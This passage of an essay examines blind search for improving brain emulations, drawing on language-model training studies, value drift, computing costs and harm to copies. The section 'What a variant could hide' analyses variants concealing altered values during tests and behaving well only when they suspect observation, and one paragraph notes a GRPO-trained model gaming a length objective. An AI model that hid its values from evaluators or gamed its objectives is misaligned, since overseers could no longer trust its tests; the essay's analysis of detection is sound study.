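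With this method, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. A model with 14 billion weights improved from 13% to 30% on one year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the next year's. On problems from another competition, HMMT, it improved only from 11% to 13%.

The same researchers also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients, using up to 1,048,576 variants at a time. It predicted text slightly better than a small network of a different design that they had trained by gradient descent. Blind search can therefore build abilities in a network that starts with none, but training with the largest population took about 180 times as many hours on graphics processors as gradient descent.

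### Why thirty variants were enough

An evolution strategy can make progress without measuring any individual slope accurately. This is how 30 variants per step could improve a network with billions of weights, even though the earlier estimate was that finding the slopes of 30,000 settings in an emulation would take about half a million runs.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked out the average improvement from one step. In simplified form it is

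S − C/N,

where N is the number of variants. S is the gain from the part of the step that goes in a useful direction, and it does not depend on N. The rest of the step goes sideways at random. C measures how much harm this sideways movement does, added up over all directions. With more variants, more of the sideways movement cancels out, so the harm shrinks. Once it is negligible, adding variants no longer helps. When Dailey and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, they reached this point at about 30 variants.

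For every unit that the weights moved in a useful direction, they still moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones (roughly √(7 billion / 30)). This did little harm on the puzzles because most directions hardly affected the score. In Fisher's terms, the language model seems to have far fewer traits that matter than it has weights. If all 7 billion directions had mattered equally, C would have been enormous and 30 variants would have been far too few. Whether a small batch of variants would be enough for an emulation depends on how many directions matter in a brain, which nobody knows.

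For much of the training, all 30 variants did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving, which gives the paper its title. The nudges were large enough to damage every variant, but some did less damage than others, probably because part of each went in a good direction. Averaging the nudges, with more weight on the better ones, kept the good parts and cancelled out much of the damage. Moving the original a smaller distance towards only the best of the 30 also worked, but more slowly.

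Smaller nudges produced some variants that beat the original, but the original then improved more slowly. Each model gave the same answer every time, so its score didn't vary by chance between runs, but tiny changes to the weights made scores jump irregularly. With small nudges, these jumps hid the real differences between variants.

This would be bad news for the variants of an emulation. In the mathematical model that Dailey and colleagues use, there is a size of nudge that gives the fastest progress. At that size, the average variant scores below the original by

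L × √(k/2),

where L is the standard deviation due to luck and k is roughly the number of directions that matter. In the earlier (invented) example, luck gives a one-hour test a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If 100 directions matter, the average variant would be about 36 points worse than the original. Ten-hour tests would reduce this to about 11 points, because luck would matter less. The formula assumes that scores fall off smoothly, which may not hold for such large drops, and the experimenters could choose smaller nudges and accept slower progress. But the quickest search could consist almost entirely of badly impaired copies.

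### Guessing once and taking a vote

Gan and Isola (2026) used an even simpler method in *Neural Thickets*. In a single round, they made up to 5,000 random variants of a language model, tested each on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and let them vote on the answers to new problems. With the same amount of computing in training, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy, but each answer took more computing because all 50 variants had to run.

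The method worked because a surprisingly large share of the random changes helped, including most of them on some tasks, and this share rose with the size of the model. Voting added almost nothing to a model with 0.1 billion weights, but the gains became large at around 1.5 billion. The method failed on untrained models of every size.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Random changes to an untrained network did nothing useful. After the network had learned many kinds of curve, random changes made it continue the same curve in many different ways, some of them much more accurate than the original prediction. A network that had learned only straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so random changes did not improve it. This suggests that random changes mostly bring out what a network has already partly learned. An adult's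 brain has learned many different things, so it might respond the same way, but nobody has tested this.

Across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, the variants that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. Some of the improvement was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 19 percentage points of the improvement came from giving answers in the required format, and about 12 came from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

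Changing the weights may not have been necessary. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then left the weights unchanged and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some words over others. With the same number of variants, this raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 63% to 81%, while changing all the weights raised it to 75%. A larger search with altered weights matched this score, and across 28 combinations of model and task the two methods were mostly indistinguishable.

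They also asked the unaltered model each question many times, with some randomness in its answers, and took a vote. This scored 92.1% on Countdown, about the same as voting among altered models (91.7%), but did somewhat worse on the mathematics problems. Selecting good variants mattered more for weaker models. When the researchers averaged the selected variants into a single model, almost all of the gain disappeared, and on the mathematics problems the averaged model was slightly worse than the original.

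Much of the gain thus came from having many different attempts and a way to combine them. Owners of an emulation could do the same by running several unaltered copies on the same problem with different random numbers and taking a vote. This would help most with questions that have a definite answer; it is harder to see how a vote could produce a good novel. Gan and Isola got most of the improvement into a single model by training it on the committee's answers, but that is closer to education than to blind search. The criticism also applies less to evolution strategies, which produce one improved network that needs no vote.

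### Selecting networks that learn faster

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) selected networks for what they could do after a little training, whereas all the experiments above selected them for what they could already do. In each generation, Midler and Vazquez trained every network briefly by gradient descent, scored the results and chose the best networks as parents. The next generation inherited the weights that the parents had before training, with small random changes, so it did not inherit what the parents had learned, much as children do not inherit their parents' memories.

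After 2,000 generations, the selected networks kept a pole balanced for an average of only 5 time steps, no better than untrained ones, while ordinary selection and gradient descent both reached the maximum of 1,000. On a second task, learning facts such as that a canary can fly, 4,000 generations also brought no improvement before training. But when fully trained, these networks needed only 148 passes through the facts to reach the target, instead of 1,597. Testing them only before training would not have shown this improvement.

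The method would suit emulations well. Experimenters could teach each variant something new, score how well it learned, and then apply the winner's changes to a copy that had never had the lessons. But the evidence is thin. The networks were tiny, and they learned faster at the same task the researchers had used to select them, so they may not learn faster in general. The editors of eLife, which published the work, rated the evidence "incomplete".

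The search also used far more training than it saved. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each, 4,000 generations took 40 million passes, and the result saves about 1,450 passes each time someone trains it. The search would therefore make up for the passes it used only after about 28,000 trainings. That wouldn't be worthwhile for one student, but it could make sense for an emulation that its owners planned to copy tens of thousands of times and train for different jobs.

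### From networks to emulations

The strongest reason for optimism about brain emulations is that blind search has improved large, opaque networks on hard problems. Random changes to billions of weights worked because the networks were less fragile than expected and relatively few directions in weight space mattered, and brains might turn out to be similar. Before 2025, most programmers thought such changes were hopeless, for much the same reasons that people give about brains.

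However, the tests were unusually convenient. Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku experiment ran for 500 rounds, each with 30 variants answering 800 puzzles, or 12 million answers in all. A program could mark every answer instantly. If an emulation took a minute over each puzzle, the same experiment would take 200,000 hours of subjective time, or about 100 working years. Harder skills take longer to test, and many have no answer key. The language models also started afresh with each puzzle, whereas an emulation stays awake for hours and carries its mood and fatigue from one problem to the next, so a change that does no harm in a single short answer might do a lot of harm over a day.

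The sideways movement could also do harm that the tests do not measure. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports that as models learned Countdown through an evolution strategy, they steadily got worse at something they could do before. Their weights moved about 1,000 times as far as they did under GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had found more reassuring results when they used an evolution strategy to train a model to give shorter answers. Its behaviour changed less than under GRPO for a similar score, and it never cheated, while GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense. The two findings are compatible, because a model can behave much as before on questions like those in its training and still lose other abilities. For an emulation, those other abilities would include nearly everything that makes up a person's life. The study of forgetting followed only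 one other ability, so the full extent of the damage is unknown.

Researchers have also used evolutionary search to find settings that make a coarse model of the whole human brain match a particular person (*Evolution With Purpose*, 2026). Such models are far too simple to think or take a test. Allowing more settings to vary generally improved the match, but not when the search introduced them in a shuffled order. The results held up for other people only when the order followed the known hierarchy of the brain. Even in this simple model, the extra settings were not much use without some knowledge of how the brain is organised.

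## Changes in values and other side effects that tests miss

Guppies bred for bigger brains also developed smaller guts, although nobody was selecting for small guts. A search for cleverer emulations could also change traits that nobody was trying to change, including the emulations' values. Value drift, a gradual change in values across successive variants, could be hard to reverse, because a variant with new values might not want the old ones back.

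### Why selecting for ability moves other traits

A single change can affect two traits. For example, more dopamine might help a variant concentrate and also make it more reckless. If the changes that raise ability also tend to reduce patience, choosing the most able variants means choosing less patient ones.

Breeders have a formula for this, which Walsh (2021), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives in two steps. In terms of emulations, the chosen variants beat the average variant in true ability by i × r × σ, the same product of selection intensity, test accuracy and spread of effects as in the gain from one round. Each extra point of ability comes with ρ × τ/σ points of the second trait, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects and τ is the standard deviation of the effects on the second trait. Multiplying these gives the correlated change per round:

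i × r × ρ × τ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the experimenters keep the top 1% of variants (a selection intensity of 2.67), the test accuracy is 0.7 and the correlation with patience is −0.2. Patience then falls by 2.67 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.37 standard deviations a round, and by about 3.7 over ten rounds if nothing corrects it. These are standard deviations of the effects of changes, not of the differences between people. If the first is a fifth of the second, an emulation that began with average patience would be less patient than about 77% of people after ten rounds.

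The formula leaves out two other sources of drift. The first is the harm that blind changes may do on average, which the formula misses because it only compares the chosen variants with the average variant. In the running example, blind changes lower ability by an average of 10 points, which is twice the standard deviation of their effects. If they damage patience as badly, each round lowers patience by two standard deviations even when the two traits are uncorrelated, because selection makes up for the damage only in the trait it acts on. A helpful correlation of 0.5 would recover less than half of the loss. The second source is luck, which matters if only one winner survives each round. The winner's patience could have moved either way, typically by one standard deviation, and over ten rounds these random movements typically add up to about three standard deviations.

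Nobody could work out the correlation by studying ordinary people. Even if clever people are kinder on average, a change that makes someone cleverer may not make them kinder. Walsh makes a similar point about breeding. If parents that score well on one trait also score high on another, their offspring may be higher, lower or no different on the second trait, because the parents' high scores on it may come from their environment. The experimenters would have to measure both traits in the variants themselves.

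Research on embryo selection shows how hard it is to guess which traits will change. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* discusses a warning from Turley and colleagues that choosing embryos likely to get more education could also change traits the parents did not select for. *Splitting schizophrenia* found a difference between two illnesses that few people would have predicted. In data on 381,688 British adults, people with a higher genetic risk of bipolar disorder had slightly more education, while the genetic risk of schizophrenia made no difference.

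### Changes that ordinary tests overlook

Some brain injuries change how people behave but barely affect their test scores. The best-known modern case is EVR, an accountant who had a tumour removed from the front of his brain. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, his intelligence and memory were above average after the damage, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. But he divorced twice in two years, went bankrupt after going into business with a disreputable partner, and could take two hours to choose a restaurant. He had learned the usual social rules and followed them for most of his life, as *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* notes, but he stopped acting on them. A variant with the same damage might pass an ability test and give good answers to written questions about right and wrong.

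EVR lost brain tissue, and doctors remember cases like his because they are so striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often a change that raises ability would also drastically change character. But these cases do show that an ability test can miss such a change. Experimenters could add tests for the kinds of damage that neurologists already know about. However, neurologists learned about this kind from how patients lived, and blind changes might cause kinds that no patient has ever had.

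Drugs can have similar effects, which matters for targeted changes. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied people with Parkinson's disease in Luxembourg. Of 253 patients who took dopamine agonists (drugs that mimic dopamine), 15.4% had problems with impulse control, such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 6.9% of the 217 patients who did not take them. The study did not assign the drugs at random, so the patients who took them may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

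Even people looking for such problems can miss many of them. Binck and colleagues relied on one item of a standard questionnaire. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* gives rates of 26.5 to 29.3% from another large study. The patients were different, but part of the difference in rates between the two studies may come from how thoroughly the researchers looked.

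### Harm that appears after testing

In the Luxembourg study, impulse control problems became more common over two years among patients on dopamine agonists. Most tests of a variant would be far shorter than that.

Huntington's disease may be a more extreme case. It comes from a stretch of DNA that repeats too many times in one gene, and most patients develop it as adults. *Antagonistic pleiotropy in mice carrying a CAG repeat expansion* reports that the brain has lost 10 to 20% of its weight by the end. Yet the faulty gene may be an advantage early in life. *Childhood to Adult Neurodevelopment in Gene-Expanded Huntington’s Disease (ChANGE-HD) study protocol* reports that, in a University of Iowa study of children from affected families, those with more repeats had better cognitive skills and larger brains. A larger study is under way to check this. If the finding holds, someone who tested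 children's brains and kept the best would be favouring a fatal illness.

Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy, which means that one gene helps in one way and harms in another. George Williams proposed in 1957 that it explains much of ageing, because natural selection can favour a gene that helps animals reproduce even if it harms them later. *Pleiotropic Effects of mTOR and Autophagy During Development and Aging* notes that tests of his idea have had contradictory results. But his logic still applies to the search, because the experimenters choose a winner when the ten-hour test ends and so don't select against harm that starts afterwards. Natural selection usually acts on animals for much longer than that before they reproduce.

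An emulation that did not model cell death could not get Huntington's disease, but it could go wrong slowly in other ways. A variant whose synapses strengthened more easily might learn faster for a year, then start losing old memories as new ones overwrote them. Hanson suggested that even unaltered emulations might go mad, or become less able to learn, after a few hundred or a thousand subjective years. A change might make this happen much sooner without affecting the first week.

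### Three accounts of value drift

Values would change in Hanson's market of copyable workers even if nobody altered the emulations. The market favours those who will work hard for little pay, and the most common values would soon be those of a few unusual people. He thought selection would favour emulations that spend little on leisure and see the deletion of a short-lived copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Emulations that were reluctant to copy themselves would become rarer, and in the long run so would those that copied themselves recklessly and ran out of money.

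The search could select for motivation even if its owners only wanted to raise ability, because a test of how much work a variant does in a day partly measures how willing it is to work. Like Tryon's food-loving "bright" rats, the top variants might owe part of their success to motivation, because they were obedient or didn't mind tedious work. Some owners would welcome this, so they would be less likely to correct it.

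Shulman was more worried about competition. If emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, a lineage with a small advantage can expand enormously, while one that falls behind can't cover its costs. Owners might then have to adopt changes that raise output even if they also raise the risk of insanity or altered values. He thought this could eventually produce a population that earlier generations would consider worthless. A country that banned such changes might lose out to countries that didn't. On this account, drift could continue even if everyone could see it, because anyone who turned down the gains would fall behind.

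Shulman also argued that copying could keep values stable. Owners could test a saved emulation exhaustively, put copies of it in staged situations and observe its software directly. They could then make any number of copies with the same motives, and delete each copy after a limited time, before its experiences changed it. This would prevent drift due to experience, but it wouldn't undo a shift that came from altering the brain. Another drawback is that workers who always go back to the same saved state never build up experience.

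A more hopeful proposal from online discussions of the loop is to run the rounds slowly, so that each improved generation has time to work out how to change the search and make the next one drift less. Another version would stop after a few rounds, while the emulations were only slightly cleverer than people and still had roughly human values, and hand the research over to them. Supporters accept that both proposals require coordination, because anyone who kept going at full speed would get ahead. They therefore tend to prefer strict regulation, or a single owner, to open access. They also point out that the people most willing to run such a search on copies of themselves would be those who weren't troubled by producing many broken minds, and who might not be especially careful about values either.

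Stopping early would limit the drift. With the numbers above, three rounds would shift patience by 1.1 standard deviations rather than 3.7. Handing the research over to the emulations is harder to judge, because they would already have drifted by the time they decided how much drift was acceptable. Their new values might make further drift seem harmless. I would be more comfortable with it if copies of the untouched original kept a veto.

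### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to screen variants on values as well as ability. Suppose a variant passes only if each of its values has shifted by less than one standard deviation of the shifts across all variants. If the shifts average zero, are independent of one another and are unrelated to ability, about 68% of variants pass on any one value. With perfect tests and no screening on values, the best of 1,000 variants gained about 6 points of ability. If the experimenters screen on three values, 318 variants pass and the best of them gains about 4.5 points. If they screen on ten, only 22 pass and even the best is slightly less able than the original.

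Screening on a few values therefore loses little of the gain, but screening on everything that matters about a person could eliminate it. The experimenters could compensate by making more variants, but they would need about 45,000 to have 1,000 left after screening on ten values. They would also have to decide which values to check and how much change to allow, and they might disagree about whether to accept a variant that had become less patient but more generous.

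Researchers should compare each variant with the saved original as well as with the previous winner. Otherwise, they could approve ten small shifts in a row without detecting the total. If the random variation in a values test is as large as the spread of the effects, they would need about 57 runs to reliably detect a shift of 0.37 standard deviations. Ten such shifts in the same direction would add up to 3.7 standard deviations, which would usually show up in a single run against the original.

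Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, a report on how advanced AI could make institutions last, distinguishes giving a system the intended values from keeping them stable over long periods. An emulation starts with a particular person's values, so the experimenters' main problem is keeping them. They can compare a variant with the saved original, which stays fixed, but people's values also change with age and experience. For a fair comparison, they would have to run an untouched copy for as long as the variant and through similar events.

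A fixed standard also limits the search. If the experimenters allow patience to fall by at most one standard deviation in total, and it falls by 0.37 a round, they will reach the limit in the third round. To continue, they would need changes that raise ability without reducing patience, and there may be few of them.

Long observation slows progress. As *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response* explains, breeders calculate their rate of progress by dividing the gain from a round by the round's length. With ten-hour tests, ten rounds take 100 hours of subjective time. If the experimenters also watch each winner for a working year of 2,000 hours before the next round, progress is about 200 times slower. This may matter less if emulations run fast. At 100 times human speed, ten subjective years take about five weeks, and a 40-year watch for something like Huntington's disease takes about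 five months.

Running many copies helps experimenters find rare harms, but not harms that appear after the test ends. If 300 copies of a variant lived for a year and none went mad, the experimenters could be 95% confident that the risk in the first year was below 1%, but they would not have measured the risk in the second year.

The search could also continue while earlier winners were being observed, as long as nobody put a variant to work until its observation ended. This saves time, but every later winner inherits the changes made before it. If each round's change has a 5% chance of doing delayed harm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten changes will. The experimenters could try to remove only the harmful change, but if later changes depended on it, they might have to throw away several rounds of work.

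### What a variant could hide

All these remedies assume that variants behave in tests as they would elsewhere. But a variant remembers what the original knew when its state was saved, which may include the purpose of the tests and what happens to variants that fail. A variant whose values have changed may therefore have good reason to behave during tests as the original would have.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 able variants have unacceptable values, and 20 of those hide them successfully. A test that catches 90% of the other 80 and never fails a good variant leaves 28 bad variants among 928. This usefully reduces the share of bad variants from 10% to 3%, but 20 of the 28 that remain are hiding their values. A second test of the same kind would remove about seven more bad variants and none of those 20. Repeating a values test therefore helps much less than repeating an ability test, because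 luck varies between tests, while a variant that hides its values in one test may also hide them in the next.

Hanson noted that people often give themselves away through unconscious facial expressions, and that emulations may have more conscious control over theirs. Cleverer variants would probably also be better at recognising staged situations, so the values test might become less accurate as the search succeeded.

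The experimenters would have some advantages that employers and police officers lack. They could put a variant in a staged situation, reset the variant so that it remembered nothing of the attempt, and try again with one detail changed. They could also make variants from a copy saved before the original had heard of the project. These variants would have less reason to suspect a test, though a clever one might work out that it was being tested.

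A variant may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. If it thinks that 99 out of 100 chances to steal are tests, it will probably take none of them. Its owners could use this by staging occasional tests for as long as they employ it, but they would not learn what it would do if it were sure nobody was watching. Walsh explains that breeders treat the same trait in two environments as two separate, correlated traits, because a crop that does best at a research station may not do best in a poor farmer's field. Honesty under test and honesty at work may also be separate traits, in which case selecting for one would improve the other only as far as they were correlated.

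Observing the software directly, as Shulman suggests, would avoid the problem if anyone knew what a hidden motive looked like in a brain. Without that knowledge, the experimenters could still compare a variant's brain activity with the original's in the same staged situation. If the original answered a question about loyalty at once and the variant gave the same answer after much more deliberation, they would have a reason to investigate. However, a blind change could also alter brain activity in many harmless ways, so they should expect many false alarms.

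## What the search costs in computing, and when it pays

Long tests, repeat tests and screening for values all use computing, and somebody has to pay for it. The total for a search is

rounds × variants × seconds of testing × FLOPS per emulation.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOPS is the number it performs per second. Running time is measured in subjective seconds, as the emulation experiences them, and the FLOPS figure is what one emulation needs to run at human speed. Running the variants faster doesn't change the total number of operations, since a computer that works twice as fast finishes in half the time.

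Suppose the experimenters test 1,000 variants for 100 subjective hours each, and an emulation needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, so one round takes 1,000 × 360,000 × 10¹⁸, or 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The experimenters can choose the number of variants and the length of the tests, but they have much less control over how much computing an emulation needs. Plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of ten billion.

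### How much computing one emulation needs

Most of the disagreement is about how much biological detail an emulation must include. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) calculated the computing power needed at many levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues note that these estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered three levels most plausible. An emulation that treats neurons as fairly simple units that fire would need about 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Modelling each cell's electrical behaviour in detail raises this to 10²², and adding the cells' chemistry raises it to 10²⁵.

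A search may need a more detailed emulation than ordinary work does. Mimicking a drug properly requires a model that includes the drug's receptors, so the changes with the best evidence behind them might be possible only in the emulations that take the most computing to test.

Some of the lower figures are estimates of a different quantity. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOPS would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, by whatever method. His central estimate was 10¹⁵, and the estimates he found most plausible went no higher than a few times 10¹⁷. But a program that did the brain's work in some more efficient way would not be an emulation, so these figures don't show how much computing it would take to test one. Hanson also used 10¹⁵ in 1994, as an assumption in a calculation about tiny robot bodies,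 but he was counting instructions per second, which Sotala warns can't be reliably converted into FLOPS.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online memo from 2026, estimates the computing required using data collected by Zanichelli and colleagues. It starts from a moderately detailed model that needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS, nearly all of it for synapses. The model updates each of the human brain's about 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, and each update takes about 8 operations.

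Most of those updates are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so usually nothing has happened at the synapse since the last update. A program could instead compute a synapse's state only when a signal arrives. This takes about 100 operations per signal, but if signals arrive once a second on average, the total for all the synapses falls to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The neurons still need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. After allowing for overheads and for long-term learning, which the original model leaves out, the memo estimates a total of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS. This estimate is rough, because an AI model wrote most of the appendices that contain the arithmetic and nobody has run such a program on thousands of chips.

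| Source | What the figure covers | FLOPS | One round, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | an assumed brain model | 10¹⁵ (instructions per second) | about 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Carlsmith, for Open Philanthropy | the brain's tasks, by any method | 10¹⁵ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | moderate detail, updating synapses only when signals arrive | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 1.1 to 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
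| The same memo | moderate detail, updating everything | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | simple neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | detailed electrical behaviour | 10²² | 3.6 × 10³⁰ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | cell chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10³³ |

For a fairly simple emulation, 10¹⁸ looks reasonable. If thinking depends on details that such a model leaves out, the true figure could be thousands or millions of times higher.

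For comparison, consider the computation used to train a large AI model. xAI built a cluster called Colossus with 100,000 H100 chips and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ FLOPS. A training run that used the whole cluster for three months at 40% of its peak (both assumptions) would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One round of the search would take slightly more computation than this at 10¹⁸ FLOPS per emulation, about a thousandth as much at 10¹⁵, and more than ten million times as much at 10²⁵. No likely growth in clusters would make the search feasible at 10²⁵ FLOPS per emulation.

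This comparison makes emulations look cheaper than they would be. AI training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the H100 has special circuits for that. According to the memo, a brain simulation can't use those circuits and gets about 67 trillion FLOPS from each chip, against roughly 1,000 trillion in training. It also needs a huge amount of memory, because the chips must store every synapse's state even when the synapse is idle. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100s for one emulation, and Schons gives the same number. At $2 an hour for each chip, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. One round takes 100,000 emulation-hours, so it would cost $4 billion.

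### How long it would take

If all the variants in a round run at the same time, 100 rounds of 100 hours take 10,000 subjective hours. That is 417 days at human speed, or 10 hours at a thousand times human speed. The 2024 simulation in China ran at 1/120th of natural speed, and at that rate the search would take about 137 years.

The 10-hour version would need a different kind of computer. In the memo's model, the chips update the neurons every 100 microseconds of subjective time and must exchange signals before the next update. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds to do so, which is just about possible according to the memo. At a thousand times human speed they have a tenth of a microsecond, but a message takes about one microsecond to cross the network and return. Adding chips doesn't help, because the signals still have to travel between them. At five times human speed,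 the 100 rounds take 83 days. Hanson imagined uploads running about 260 times faster than people, which would cut the search to a day and a half, but he assumed molecular-scale mechanical computers, which nobody has built.

Even running the variants at the same time would be difficult. At 20,000 chips each, 1,000 variants need 20 million chips. The memo estimates that the world's AI computing will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so a single round would use half of it for 100 hours.

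### Ways to spend less

Experimenters could test a change in one region of a brain before testing it in the whole brain. They would record the signals that reach that region in the original, replay them to an altered copy of the region, and compare its output with the original region's. If the region contains 1% of the brain's synapses and each replay lasts an hour, screening 100,000 changes takes about 1,000 emulation-hours, or 1% of a full round.

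However, the replayed signals would stay the same whatever the altered region did, whereas in a whole brain the other regions would react. A region also can't take an exam, so the experimenters would learn little about which changes make someone think better. This screening could catch changes that stop a circuit from working, but it would miss harm that appears only when many regions work together.

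They could also stop failing variants early. If 900 of the 1,000 variants are plainly broken after an hour, and only the other 100 complete the 100-hour test, the round takes 10,900 emulation-hours instead of 100,000. Successive halving saves a little more. Starting with 1,024 variants, and halving their number each time the test doubles in length from 1 hour up to 64, takes 7,168 hours. But stopping early may discard variants that do badly at first and would have done well later. The experimenters also couldn't do it with an evolution strategy, which needs every variant to finish the same test.

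Searching fewer settings saves the most computing. In the earlier example, measuring the effects of 50 global dials took about 800 one-hour runs, while measuring those of 30,000 properties of cell types took about half a million. At $40,000 an hour, the dials would cost $32 million and the cell-type properties $20 billion. But adjusting only the dials soon stops producing gains, and it would miss improvements that depend on one type of cell, including most of those that resemble the changes in the cleverer mice.

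Each test would need less computing if the emulation took less computing to run. The memo suggests deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses, which might cut the memory the emulation needs by a factor of 2 to 10, although nobody has checked whether a detailed brain model would still work afterwards. Deleting most of a person's synapses is also a drastic change to make before the search has begun. The experimenters could use the thinned-out emulation only for screening and retest the most successful changes in the full one, but this would work only if the same changes helped in both.

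Sharing one stored copy of the original can save memory when running variants of a language model, but it would save little with variants of an emulation, because their synapses would start to change in different ways as soon as they began to learn.

### When a round pays for itself

Suppose a round produces a change that makes an emulation 1% more productive, and the owners apply it to a million copies that each work 2,000 hours a year. The extra output equals 20 million hours of work a year. The round used 100,000 emulation-hours, which the extra output makes up for in less than two days. If it took 100 rounds to find the change, the extra output would still make up for the search in six months.

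This calculation leaves out the price of an emulation-hour because it compares the hours a round uses with the hours it returns. The result depends on the number of working copies and the size of the gain. To recover the hours used in one round within a year, a 1% gain requires 5,000 copies, while a 20% gain requires only 250.

The change must also work in all the copies. Suppose the million workers are copies of 1,000 different people, with 1,000 copies of each, and the change helps only the lineage in which the experimenters found it. The total gain is then 20,000 hours a year, and it takes five years to recover the time spent on the round. If the owners could not make the change in copies that had already learned their jobs, they would also have to train new ones. If the job takes 1,000 hours to learn, a worker who gains 20 hours a year would need 50 years to make up for the training.

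The price of running emulations limits how many copies anyone would employ. The memo estimates that an hour of an emulation's work would at first cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. Few employers would pay that, and running a million copies at once would take 500 times the world's AI computing at the end of 2026. With 1% of the world's AI computing at that date, a share the memo calls generous, owners could run 20 emulations. One round of the search would occupy all 20 for about seven months. Even if they then worked around the clock, a 1% gain would take 57 years to make up for those seven months. A 20% gain would take about three years, so a search at this stage would make sense only for someone who expected a very large improvement.

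Early owners would probably do better to scan another person. According to the memo, scanning a human brain with optimised equipment would cost about $4 billion, the same as one round, although Schons expects tens of billions. Someone chosen for their talent at a particular job could easily be more than 1% better at it.

The owners could also wait for cheaper computers, but this might take longer than they expect. Sotala reports that Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS by about 2019. Supercomputers of roughly that power now exist, but they typically cost around $600 million. Memory has improved more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues find that a recent leading supercomputer has about 42,400 times as much processing power as one from 2004, but only 540 times as much memory. If memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, the emulation's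 price will fall more slowly than the price of a FLOP.

There may never be a million emulations at work. The easy payback depends on Hanson's economy of uploads, in which artificial intelligence remains too hard to build and employers still need human minds. According to the memo, AI that can do most human work will probably arrive first. By its estimate, the chips for one emulation could run more than 1,000 copies of a leading AI model, and emulations will probably never be able to compete for ordinary work. If that is right, only a few emulations would exist, for purposes that require a particular person, and making them 1% more productive would not justify a round.

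### Keeping the gains

Even when a search is worth far more than it costs, the people who pay for it may not get their money back. Shulman points out that if an improved emulation copies itself as much as it can, the copies compete until their wages barely cover the cost of their hardware. Employers and their customers then get nearly all the benefit. The experimenters need some way to limit copying so they can charge more for the improved emulation than it costs to run.

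For example, suppose an ordinary emulation earns $10 an hour, which is also what its hardware costs. Employers would pay up to $10.10 for one that is 1% more productive. With a million copies working 2,000 hours a year, the extra 10 cents brings in $200 million a year, while a round of 100,000 hours costs $1 million. If anyone can copy the improved emulation freely, the extra 10 cents disappears. To recover their costs, the experimenters must prevent free copying for only two days if the search took one round, but for six months if it took 100. Piracy is therefore a greater threat to long searches, which are also the most likely to produce large gains.

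Patents and copyrights could help, but Shulman expects serious ethical and practical difficulties in applying them to emulations. He also expects businesses to be more tempted to pirate emulations than any existing software, because labour would make up a much larger share of their costs than software does. Hanson thought emulations would have their own reasons to resist piracy. Pirates who stole one copy might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves, so emulations might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption, or rig their artificial skulls to self-destruct if anyone broke in.

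A pirate might not need to steal an emulation if the improvement also works in unrelated ones. Its description could be as short as the name of a receptor and a percentage, which one employee could memorise. When an improvement works only in the emulation where the experimenters found it, the description is useless to anyone without a copy of that emulation. The improvements that would help the most people are therefore the hardest to charge for, and governments might have to pay for finding them, as they do for basic research.

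Copies could also agree not to flood the market. Hanson suggested that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, and sell its labour above cost to recover what it had spent on training. Shulman thought that groups whose members shared the same stable goals would be especially good at this. Each member would refrain from copying itself for the good of the group, even without a court to enforce the agreement. The group could then spend the profits on more experiments. A company whose emulations wanted to make copies for their own benefit would have to spend money policing them, leaving less for the next round of experiments.

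## Harm to the copies and the deletion of failures

If experimenters test 1,000 variants of a person in each of 100 rounds, they make 100,000 copies. If each copy runs for 100 hours, together the copies live through 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years, of subjective time. Shulman expected most altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill, and thought that such experiments would be feasible only if the experimenters could delete the failures and reuse the hardware.

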